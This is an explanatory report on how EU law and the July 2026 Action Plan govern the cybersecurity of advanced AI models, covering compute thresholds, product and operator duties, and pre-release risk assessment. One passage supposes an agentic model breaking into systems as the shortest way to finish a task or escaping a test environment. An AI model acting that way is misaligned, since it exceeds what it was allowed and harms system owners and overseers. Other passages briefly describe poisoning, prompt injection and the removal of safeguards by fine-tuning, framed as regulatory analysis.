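# How the EU Regulates the Cybersecurity of Advanced AI Models and Coordinates AI-Related Cyber Risk

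## Background: AI models that can hack, and the EU laws and bodies concerned

The European Union (EU) relies on five laws and a policy paper, rather than a single law, to govern the cybersecurity of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). All five laws are older than the AI models that now cause the most concern. The policy paper, the *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 7 July 2026, sets out how the European Commission, the EU's executive, wants European institutions, governments and companies to use the laws.

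The models discussed here are general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. One of those tasks is reading and writing computer code. A model that does this well can also search code for security flaws and work out how to exploit them, and the most capable models now do so with little human help. Hospitals, banks and power companies can use this ability to protect themselves, but criminals and hostile states can use it to attack them. The models themselves have also become worth stealing.

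### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that weakens its security. For example, a program might ask for a name without checking its length, so that an overlong entry spills into neighbouring memory and changes what the program does next. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, such as an entry written so that the spill makes the computer run the attacker's instructions. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, such as a line of code that rejects overlong names.

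Fixing a software flaw takes several steps. The finder tells the manufacturer, who confirms the flaw, then writes, tests and publishes a patch. Every organisation that runs the software must then install the patch, which for a hospital or a power grid can mean taking equipment out of service. A zero-day is a flaw that the manufacturer has had no time to fix, and an N-day is one that is publicly known. N-days remain dangerous because attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw, and many organisations install patches late. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's own institutions, responded to nine significant incidents in 2025, seven of them caused by exploited vulnerabilities. Only two of those vulnerabilities were zero-days, so the others were presumably already known.

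A model that finds software flaws quickly speeds up discovery for both defenders and attackers. A manufacturer can scan its code before release and repair the flaws it finds. An attacker can scan the same code, especially if it is open source, meaning that anyone may read and reuse it. But the attacker needs only one usable flaw, while the defender has to repair all the serious ones and get the repairs onto every machine. In a July 2026 paper on the most advanced ("frontier") models, ENISA (2026), the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, concluded that these models shorten the whole process from discovering a flaw to exploiting it. The European Commission also holds that AI-assisted discovery is advancing faster than AI-assisted repair, and that this imbalance favours attackers.

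Software already contains many unrepaired flaws. The Commission cites figures from Black Duck, a software security company, showing that 98% of codebases contain open-source components. The share with at least one high-risk or critical vulnerability ranged from 80% in internet and software infrastructure to 89% in energy. Black Duck sells tools for finding such flaws, and attackers cannot always reach a flaw in a codebase. Even so, the figures explain why the Commission treats patching, not discovery, as the bottleneck.

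### Three problems that are easy to confuse

Discussions of AI and cybersecurity often run together three problems that call for different remedies.

A person can use an AI model to attack someone else, for example by finding a vulnerability in a company's network or writing a convincing fraudulent email. The model's developer can make this harder by testing what the model can do, training it to refuse harmful requests, and limiting who may use it. Potential victims can also protect themselves by patching vulnerabilities faster.

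Attackers may target an AI model itself. A thief may copy its weights, the trained numerical parameters that determine how it behaves, and then run it without the developer's safeguards. Others may corrupt the model by planting false or malicious material in its training data (poisoning) or by hiding instructions in a web page or email that it will read while working (prompt injection). Protecting a model starts with ordinary computer security for the developer's own systems.

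The remaining problem is that a model may break into a system without any attacker directing it. This can happen when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with access to other computers, and breaking in is the shortest way to finish a job that an honest user gave it. The relevant safeguards are monitoring, confinement and the ability to stop the model.

A measure that works on one of these problems may do nothing for another. Vetting customers keeps some criminals from using a model, but it does not restrain a model that oversteps a vetted customer's instructions. Strong protection of the weights stops a thief, but it does not stop a paying user from misusing the model. One problem can also lead to another, since someone who steals a model will probably want to attack others with it.

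The Action Plan deals almost entirely with attacks that use AI models. Its coverage of attacks on models consists mostly of some research funding and one sentence in which the Commission refers the reader to the EU's AI Act for poisoning, prompt injection and similar risks. None of its nine key actions concerns a model that acts harmfully on its own. The AI Act covers that problem. It defines "systemic risk" by the effects of a model's capabilities on public safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and does not require that a person intended those effects.

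### Evidence that the threat has changed

ENISA published two reports in the autumn of 2026 that rest on different kinds of evidence. The annual *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026*, published in September, counts and analyses incidents during 2025. The *2026 Report on the State of Cybersecurity in the Union* followed on 10 November. Article 18 of the EU law NIS2, as reproduced in *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, requires ENISA to produce such a report every two years with the Commission and the Cooperation Group, in which the Member States work together on network security, and to present it to the European Parliament.

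In the November report ENISA rated the threat to the EU as "substantial". EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026) explains that, by the agency's definition, this means attackers may target organisations directly or breach them through recently discovered vulnerabilities, and serious disruption of essential services and EU institutions is a realistic possibility. Because the threat "remains" substantial, the rating does not itself show that matters have become worse, but ENISA's findings on AI do show change. *AB Siber Güvenlik Ajansı*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reports that ENISA found that AI multiplies the capacity of both attackers and defenders, and that advances in models are speeding up both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. Juhan Lepassaar, ENISA's executive director, added that recent advances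 in frontier models, together with a series of incidents in refrigeration systems across the EU, had exposed operational shortcomings and a need to share information in time.

Much of the criminal use of AI that ENISA describes improves old methods. Kitson (2026), in *European cyber security watchdog*, lists persuasive phishing messages (emails or texts that trick people into giving up passwords), faked audio and video, and deceptive websites that lure visitors into downloading malicious software. Attackers also use AI to automate finding vulnerabilities and writing malicious programs, and this use worries the Commission most.

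The same November report puts the Member States' average score on ENISA's EU Cybersecurity Index at 71.53 out of 100 in 2026. The index scores their maturity, capabilities and resources. The average for putting policy into practice at national level was lower, at 66.72. These scores measure how well countries have prepared, not how often they are attacked.

The data on attacks come from the September report (ENISA, 2026), which draws on recorded activity against Member States and organisations based in the EU. Europol, the EU's diplomatic service and information-sharing groups in the car, aviation and internet-domain industries contributed to it. ENISA made limited use of AI to collect and process the data, and its experts checked the results. Ideology drove 57.3% of the observed activity, money 29.3% and state espionage 5.9%. Denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a website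 with traffic until it stops responding, made up 51.3% of the activity. According to ENISA, attackers exploited vulnerabilities in 60.4% of the cases where they gained unauthorised access.

These percentages are based on the number of incidents, not the damage they caused. The ideological attacks mostly caused little harm, whereas ransomware, with which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, did the most harm in the short term. The executive summary gives no percentage for AI and mentions only its "continued integration" into malicious activity. The data also end with 2025, so they include no incidents involving 2026 models such as Claude Mythos, from the American developer Anthropic. ENISA expects AI to appear more often in malicious operations, but nobody can yet tell from its incident counts how much of the harm in Europe is due to AI.

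Evidence about what the models can do is stronger, because researchers can test it directly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, has given them cybersecurity tasks under controlled conditions and estimated the longest task they can complete without human help. Researchers usually measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. According to the European Commission's summary of the institute's results, the length of the longest task has been doubling over months rather than years, and the pace may be increasing.

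The Commission does not give an exact doubling time, but it matters whether the

 doubling takes months or years. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d*. For example, with a doubling time of six months, models that begin with one-hour tasks reach sixteen-hour tasks after two years. With a doubling time of two years, they reach only two-hour tasks. An organisation that reviews its defences once a year can keep up with the slower rate, but at the faster rate its review is out of date within months. However, the estimate comes from tests, and success in tests does not translate directly into success against a live network whose staff are watching for intruders.

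Some developers publish the weights of their models. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, and nobody can recall them. *Cybersecurity in the frontier AI era* (2026), CISO Community's summary of ENISA's July paper, reports an expectation that open-weight models could catch up with today's frontier models in nine to twelve months, or between April and July 2027 if counted from July 2026. This forecast could be wrong in either direction. If it is roughly right, restrictions on the leading models give European defenders less than a year to prepare before anyone can download models with similar capabilities.

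### The five laws

EU instruments differ in legal force. A regulation applies directly in every Member State, so companies must obey it even without a national law. A directive requires each Member State to achieve a result by passing its own law (called transposition), so the details differ between countries, and the duties take effect late where the national parliament acts late. A Commission communication states policy and is not binding. Of the five laws below, four are regulations and one, NIS2, is a directive. The Action Plan is a communication.

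The AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights. It applies to providers, among others. A provider is a company that develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they pose, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Following the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice is one way for providers to show that they comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

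The Cyber Resilience Act protects people and organisations that buy hardware and software products. It requires manufacturers to design these products with security in mind and deal with vulnerabilities throughout each product's life. According to the European Commission's *EU cybersecurity policies*, the Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. It will apply in full from 11 December 2027.

NIS2, the directive on network and information security, protects services that society depends on. It covers organisations in eleven sectors of high criticality, including energy, health, banking and drinking water, and in seven others, such as food, chemicals and postal services. These organisations must manage their cybersecurity risks and limit the effects of incidents. Member States had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, but in July 2026 the Commission was still calling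 on them to do so "as a matter of urgency".

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) plays a similar role in finance. It binds banks and other financial entities, and aims to keep financial services running through computer failures and attacks. Because it is a regulation, it applies without national parliaments having to pass their own laws first.

The Cyber Solidarity Act mainly gives the EU and its Member States shared means of detecting, preparing for and responding to large attacks. One of these is the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of trusted private companies that governments can call on for help after an incident. The Commission now encourages Member States to convert unused help from the Reserve into preventive work, such as scanning for vulnerabilities.

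Several of these laws can apply to one piece of technology. When a bank buys a security product that contains an AI model, the AI Act applies to the model's provider, the Cyber Resilience Act to the product's manufacturer, and DORA to the bank.

### The bodies

Responsibility is spread just as widely. No single body oversees both AI models and the organisations their misuse may harm, and several of the bodies in the table cannot order companies to act.

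| Body | What it is | Its part in AI-related cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | A part of the European Commission | Supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The Commission can demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, impose fines and restrict a model's sale |
| ENISA | The EU Agency for Cybersecurity | Advises, coordinates and runs shared services such as the European Union Vulnerability Database. It does not supervise AI providers |
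| Joint Research Centre | The Commission's scientific service | Develops, with ENISA, a secure platform for testing AI on defensive tasks |
| CERT-EU | The cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, bodies, offices and agencies | Supplies them with threat intelligence, coordinates their response to incidents and advises them on vulnerabilities |
| National CSIRTs | Computer security incident response teams, at least one in each Member State | Help organisations in their country to handle incidents and vulnerabilities |
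| National supervisors | Authorities that each Member State designates | Enforce NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act and, for most financial entities, DORA |

CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* explains that the team's legal basis is a regulation on the EU's own entities. Despite its name, CERT-EU is not an emergency team for the whole Union, so a hospital or an energy company under attack turns to its national CSIRT.

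### The Action Plan of July 2026

The Commission adopted the Action Plan in Strasbourg on 7 July 2026 as an "initial and targeted response". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters that no new legislation would accompany it. The plan therefore has no legal force, as The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* points out, and it emphasises enforcing existing rules. A provider does not break the law merely by ignoring the plan, but any duties the plan repeats from the AI Act or NIS2 are binding under those laws. The Commission would face only political consequences for missing its own deadlines.

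The plan has three pillars. The first aims to make frontier AI safe and available to European defenders. The Commission is concerned that most leading evaluators of AI models are outside the EU, as are the companies that decide who may use the most capable models. The second pillar prepares organisations in Europe for AI-powered attacks, chiefly by getting them to apply basic security measures and patch faster. The third aims to build up Europe's own AI industry for cybersecurity. A separate chapter on cooperation with partners such as the G7 and NATO contains no key actions.

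| No. | Key action | Who acts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| | **Pillar 1: safe and accessible frontier AI** | | |
| 1 | Support an EU capacity for evaluating AI models, which must include cybersecurity | Commission | 2027 |
| 2 | Write a blueprint for structured access, meaning the release of a model to selected, vetted users | Commission with ENISA | Q4 2026 |
| 3 | Develop a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity work | ENISA and Joint Research Centre | Q4 2026 |
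| | **Pillar 2: preparing Europe's defenders** | | |
| 4 | Issue guidance on AI-powered threats and on the secure use of AI in defence | ENISA with other EU entities | From Q3 2026 |
| 5 | Adapt the handling of vulnerabilities to AI | Commission, Member States, ENISA and industry | From Q3 2026 |
| 6 | Launch a pilot campaign to secure critical open-source software | ENISA with the Commission, Member States, open-source communities and others | Q4 2026 |
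| | **Pillar 3: European AI for cybersecurity** | | |
| 7 | Launch a Grand Challenge, a competition to develop AI that helps to repair vulnerabilities | Commission with the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre and ENISA | Q4 2026 |
| 8 | Aim to open the computing capacity of the EU's AI Factories to work on cyber resilience | Commission and Member States | None given |
| 9 | Develop training modules on AI for cybersecurity professionals | Commission, Member States and industry | Q4 2026 |

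Five of the nine actions are due in the last quarter of 2026. Two others began in the third quarter and have no end date. The eighth action has the weakest wording, as the Commission and the Member States "will aim to" provide access to computers and give no date.

The first and third actions sound similar but have different purposes. The evaluation capacity will support the AI Act by examining what risks a model poses and whether its provider's safeguards work. The testing platform will let public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure check how well a model performs a defensive task before they rely on it. The Commission says the platform is not for judging compliance with the Act.

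The plan is weakest on funding, particularly in its third pillar. The Commission counts EUR 200 million from two EU research and technology programmes up to the end of the current long-term budget, and EUR 100 million for young companies in strategic defence technology, some of which may go to AI and cybersecurity. It estimates that Europe would need hundreds of billions of euros, most of it private, to develop its own frontier AI capabilities. The Record compares the first two sums with the roughly $125 billion that the American company Meta was expected to invest in 2026. The evaluation capacity, the access blueprint and the patching campaign depend much less on investment of that size, and the EU can carry them out with existing bodies or ones it can fund from its current budget.

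## Deciding which rules apply to a model, a product or an operator

The AI Act attaches duties to models and the systems built on them, the Cyber Resilience Act to products, and NIS2 and DORA to organisations. To find out which laws apply, a company has to answer four separate questions, because a yes to one does not settle the others. Is this a general-purpose AI model and, if so, does it carry systemic risk? Is it a high-risk AI system? Is it a product with digital elements? Does NIS2 or DORA cover the organisation that uses or hosts it?

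### General-purpose models

To count as general-purpose under the AI Act, a model must display "significant generality" in the tasks it performs competently. Developers cannot easily measure generality, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an indicative test. A model probably qualifies if it can generate text (including computer code) or speech, or turn text into images or video, and if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication.

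The test can misclassify models in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 operations that only transcribes speech passes the test but is not general-purpose, while a model below the threshold that handles many tasks well is general-purpose. By the same reasoning, a model that could only find flaws in software might fall outside these rules, however dangerous it was. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

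### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

A general-purpose model carries systemic risk, in the Act's terms, if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. For many language models, the European Commission accepts a common estimate of that figure:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

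A token is a word or a fragment of one. For each token, the model performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to correct the parameters afterwards. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

which is a fifth above the threshold. The developer can check this against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. With Nvidia H100 chips, which peak at 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed, 10,000 chips would finish the job in about four weeks.

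The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so their total parameter count would give too high a figure.

Besides the main training run, the total includes fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and generating training text that the developer keeps private, even text it later discards. Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 80 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. If a model of the same size first generates three trillion tokens of private training text, at two operations per parameter per token, that adds 4.8 × 10^23 operations and takes the total just over the threshold.

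When developers calculate whether a model reaches the threshold, they may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities they transfer to a smaller one (distillation). Because the parent's training is excluded, a small model can acquire some of a large one's skill at finding vulnerabilities and still stay under the threshold.

The Commission allows an error of 30% in the estimate, so if the estimate is 1.2 × 10^25, the true value could be between 0.84 × 10^25 and 1.56 × 10^25. The provider must still notify the Commission, because the estimate itself exceeds the threshold.

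### Notifying the Commission and contesting the status

The provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate whether the model will meet the threshold before the main training run begins, which means the deadline can pass before the model exists.

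A provider can use the notification to argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and would normally use test results or forecasts to try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It cannot rely on safeguards, such as training the model to refuse requests for malicious software, because the Commission still treats the underlying capability as a risk that the provider must manage. The duties apply until the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the arguments. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

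The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It has to conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A provider with new reasons can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, and again six months after a refusal. Designation is the EU's main tool against a small model that is unusually good at breaking into systems, but the Commission can use it only if it knows the model exists.

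Governments and experts have argued over the threshold since before the Commission could enforce it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change the threshold.

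A higher threshold would spare companies whose large models are no longer exceptional. It would also leave more models to designation, which seems to be getting less attention. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note in which the Commission made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. The criteria probably matter more for cybersecurity, since compute is only a rough guide to how well a model can hack.

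### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

The European Commission treats a company that fine-tunes someone else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the 100-billion-parameter model above, that is 4 × 10^24 operations. If the company cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

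A company that modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the threshold takes on the duties for such models, including notification. If it modifies any other model beyond the threshold, its duties cover only the modification and the data used for it.

Few companies will come close. If a security firm fine-tunes the same model on a billion tokens of exploit code, it uses about 6 × 10^20 operations, or 0.005% of the original training compute. Yet a small change can be dangerous. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it to bypass its safeguards at minimal cost, and that even well-meaning users can weaken the safeguards by accident.

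Read strictly, the European Commission's principle would cover a company that removes a model's safeguards, since doing so could significantly change the systemic risk. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that removes safeguards with less compute could rely on that answer, which would leave responsibility with the original provider. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the risks from larger changes, which implies that it should plan for the risks from smaller ones.

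### High-risk AI systems

An AI system is something people can use, such as a model combined with an interface and other software. The AI Act classes systems as high-risk by their purpose, regardless of the size of the model inside. High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is systems that are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of them, where the product needs an independent check before sale. The second is systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including some in critical infrastructure.

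For critical infrastructure, the Act's high-risk list covers only AI systems used as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble adds that components intended solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. An AI system that monitors water pressure to prevent a burst main could therefore be high-risk, but one that monitors the water company's computers for intruders normally would not be. The European Commission describes the category more broadly in a footnote to the Action Plan, as AI systems used in critical infrastructure.

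The July 2026 amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also changed the definition of a safety component. The term now covers a component intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, and one whose failure would endanger them. A defensive agent that can disconnect pumps during an attack is a borderline case, because its purpose is cybersecurity but a mistake could cut off a town's water, so its developer would be unwise to rely on the recital alone.

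The same amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, most of which would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems connected with regulated products. The European Union said it postponed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would apply the rules were not ready on time.

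The Act also makes an exception for older systems. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it may keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, this exception ends on 2 August 2030. A private energy company could therefore buy an AI controller in 2029 that has never had to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, provided the supplier put the same design on the market before December 2027.

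### Products with digital elements

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software that companies supply commercially on the EU market and that can connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network. It also covers a product's "remote data processing", meaning processing on distant servers that the manufacturer designed, or had designed under its responsibility, and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. Manufacturers have had to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents since 11 September 2026. The remaining requirements apply from 11 December 2027, and cover products sold before then only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

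The drafters had ordinary software in mind, and some AI models fit the definition better than others. A coding agent installed on a computer fits most easily, because it is software, it connects to a network, and a company supplies it commercially. If the agent sends its work to a model on the same company's servers, that processing is probably part of the product too, because the agent cannot work without it.

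If the company offers the same model only through a web page or a programming interface, it is selling a service, which alone is not a product with digital elements. The same model on the same servers can therefore fall under the Act for customers who install the agent but not for those who use a browser. When another manufacturer builds the service into its own product, whether the Act covers the model depends on who is responsible for the model's design. A manufacturer that only buys access is not responsible for the design, but it must still consider its dependence on an outside service when it assesses its product's risks.

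Downloadable weights are harder to classify because the Act defines software as computer code, and weights are a file of numbers that a program must load before they do anything. A company that sells the weights together with the program that runs them is probably selling a product. The weights alone might count as a component, which the Act also covers when a company markets it separately, but a developer could argue that a file of numbers is not code. The Court of Justice has not yet settled this question.

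The Cyber Resilience Act exempts free open-source software only where there is no commercial activity. It therefore treats a university that publishes a model with no plan to earn money from it differently from a company that gives one away to draw customers to a paid platform. Under the AI Act's separate test, the European Commission does not regard optional paid services alongside a free model as monetisation, but it does count making users pay for the only hosted version or see advertisements there. A licence that forbids commercial use, or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, also disqualifies a model from the AI Act's open-source exemption, and models with systemic risk cannot use that exemption. A release that is exempt under one law may therefore not be exempt under the other.

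A high-risk AI system that is also a product with digital elements must meet the cybersecurity requirements of both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. To avoid duplicate work, the Cyber Resilience Act treats a system that meets its essential requirements as also meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. The European Union copied this rule into the AI Act in July 2026 to make it easier to find. The manufacturer must still meet the AI Act's separate requirements on accuracy and robustness. The rule also does not help the provider of a model with systemic risk, because the provider's duty to protect the model and its infrastructure comes from another part of the AI Act.

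### Organisations under NIS2 and DORA

NIS2 generally covers medium-sized and large organisations in its eighteen sectors, and some smaller ones. A sizeable hospital will usually be covered under the health sector. Financial entities follow DORA, which has applied since January 2025, instead of NIS2's rules on managing cyber risk and reporting incidents.

Neither law has a category for AI developers, but a developer can still come under NIS2 because of what it sells. The European Commission's list of sectors includes digital infrastructure, the management of information technology for other businesses, and research. A developer that sells access to models on its own servers may count as a cloud computing provider, which can include a provider of software as an online service. If it also monitors customers' networks for attacks, it may be a managed security service provider. A laboratory established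 in the EU could be a research organisation, which NIS2 defines as a body whose main aim is applied research for commercial use. National authorities decide these cases under their own laws, so they could reach different answers about similar companies.

NIS2 applies to cloud providers based outside the EU if they offer their services in the EU. Such a provider must appoint a representative in one of the Member States where it offers its service.

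DORA affects developers through their customers. A bank that depends on an AI service must include certain terms in its contract with the supplier, such as rights to information and audit. EU financial supervisors oversee the supplier directly only if they designate it as critical to the financial sector.

### A US model in a European product in a hospital

Suppose a US company trains the 100-billion-parameter model described above and sells access to it online, including in the EU. A Dutch manufacturer builds the model into a program that searches a network for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. The program goes on sale in January 2028, and a public hospital in Spain with 2,000 staff installs it.

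| Question | US developer | Dutch manufacturer | Spanish hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk? | Yes. It is the provider, must notify the Commission and needs a representative in the EU | Not the provider, unless its own modification is large enough | No provider duties |
| High-risk AI system? | No | Probably not, because the program serves only cybersecurity | No, but it must support its staff's understanding of AI |
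| Product with digital elements? | Probably not for the online service alone | Yes. It is the manufacturer | No manufacturer duties |
| NIS2 or DORA? | Possibly NIS2, as a cloud provider | Possibly NIS2, if it also runs security for customers | NIS2, as a healthcare provider |

Small changes to the facts can change which duties apply. If the Dutch company had launched the program in early 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act's design requirements would not apply until it substantially modified the program. If the program also detected and blocked intruders, the Act would class it as an important product and require an outside body to assess it. If the customer were a bank, DORA would replace NIS2 for most purposes.

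The AI Act would apply differently if the hospital adapted the program to sort emergency patients by urgency, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The hospital would then itself become the provider of a high-risk system. Under the text the European Union adopted in 2026, the Dutch company would have to give the hospital documentation, warnings about known failures and technical access, unless the company had clearly specified that nobody should turn the program into a high-risk system.

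The US developer could also try to avoid the European market. If it supplied the model to the Dutch company outside the EU and said nothing about where the product could be sold, the European Commission would treat the model as placed on the EU market once the product went on sale there, and the US developer would remain the provider. If the developer had clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU, the Dutch company would become the provider. It would then have to assess and reduce the systemic risks of a model it did not train and whose weights it may never have seen.

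### Models used only inside the developer's company

A developer may use its most capable model internally for months before selling it, or may never sell it. The AI Act's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission narrows this exception by counting internal use as placing on the market when the internal process is essential to a product or service for others, or when it affects the rights of people in the EU.

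A model that runs a company's customer accounts would meet either condition. A model that helps its developer design the next model would probably meet neither, although a thief could steal its weights or the model could break out of a test environment. A model that writes the code for a commercial product is a less clear case, because the company could say its engineers would manage without it.

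The gap is smaller for a developer that intends to release the model. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its main training run, and it expects notification and continuous risk assessment from an early stage if the company plans to place the model on the market. A developer with no such plan has no clear duty to notify, so the authorities may not know that the model exists. The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply, since nobody has supplied a product. NIS2 may require the company to secure its networks if it operates in a sector the directive covers, but it does not require anyone to examine what the model can do.

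### Open-weight models from providers outside the EU

For open-weight models from abroad, enforcing the rules is harder than deciding whether they apply. The AI Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and uploading the weights to a public site for download in the EU counts as placing the model on the market. The European Commission regards the company that uploads the model as the provider, not the site that hosts it. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU unless its model is genuinely open-source and does not pose systemic risk.

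A foreign developer with no office, staff or customers in the EU could ignore these rules. It would legally remain the provider, but the European Commission would have nobody in Europe to question and no way to recall the weights. Under the Commission's rule on exclusion, a European company that builds on foreign weights may become the provider if the developer clearly excludes the EU market. The company does not become the provider if the developer simply uploads the model and ignores the law, which can leave the EU with no provider it can reach.

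Such models are already in wide use. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission from a Brussels think tank, names the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models as the most widely used open-weight models worldwide. It also reports that Hugging Face, the main model-sharing site, hosts thousands of versions with their safeguards deliberately removed. Developers have no common standard for when a model is safe to release, so one company can publish weights that another would consider too dangerous.

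The Centre for Future Generations wants the EU to keep open models available. A hospital or public authority can run one on its own computers and search its systems for vulnerabilities without sending sensitive data to a foreign company. The think tank proposes a tiered system in which developers of more capable models would need stronger evidence of safety before releasing the weights. The EU would still need a way to make developers outside its reach comply. Until it has one, the party it can hold to account will often be the European organisation that runs the model. If that organisation is a hospital, NIS2 applies.

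## Assessing a model's cyber risk before release

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully. The provider must also assess and mitigate the systemic risks that the model could cause in the EU. The article does not set a minimum number of tests or a maximum level of risk, and a provider does not need official approval before it releases a model.

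The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

### What the law requires and what the Code adds

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of Member State representatives, consider the Code an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. A company that signs can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than one that proves compliance another way. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that does not sign must still meet Article 55 and show the Commission how it does so.

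| Step | AI Act | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Required, with adversarial testing | Adds open-ended testing and, in most cases, outside evaluators |
| Assess systemic risks | Required | Makes cyber offence a compulsory subject and asks for scenarios and estimates of harm |
| Decide whether the risk is acceptable | No set procedure | Requires risk tiers, a safety margin and a decision on whether to proceed |
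| Reduce the risk | Required | Gives examples of safeguards, which must withstand attempts to get round them |
| Inform the AI Office | Technical documentation on request | Requires a Model Report by the time of release |

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. The chapter concerns only models with systemic risk, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies follow it. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs said they had assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have such models.

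Providers have extra time, until 2 August 2027, to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### The Code's risk assessment

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. It must finalize the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The Framework must also include forecasts of when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached.

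During development, the company runs quick, often automated tests at points it sets in advance, for example whenever training compute passes a certain amount. Before release, it must carry out a full assessment, which begins with a list of the model's systemic risks. The company can decide whether to list most risks, but four are compulsory. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists these as cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A company must therefore include cyber offence whatever the model's intended use.

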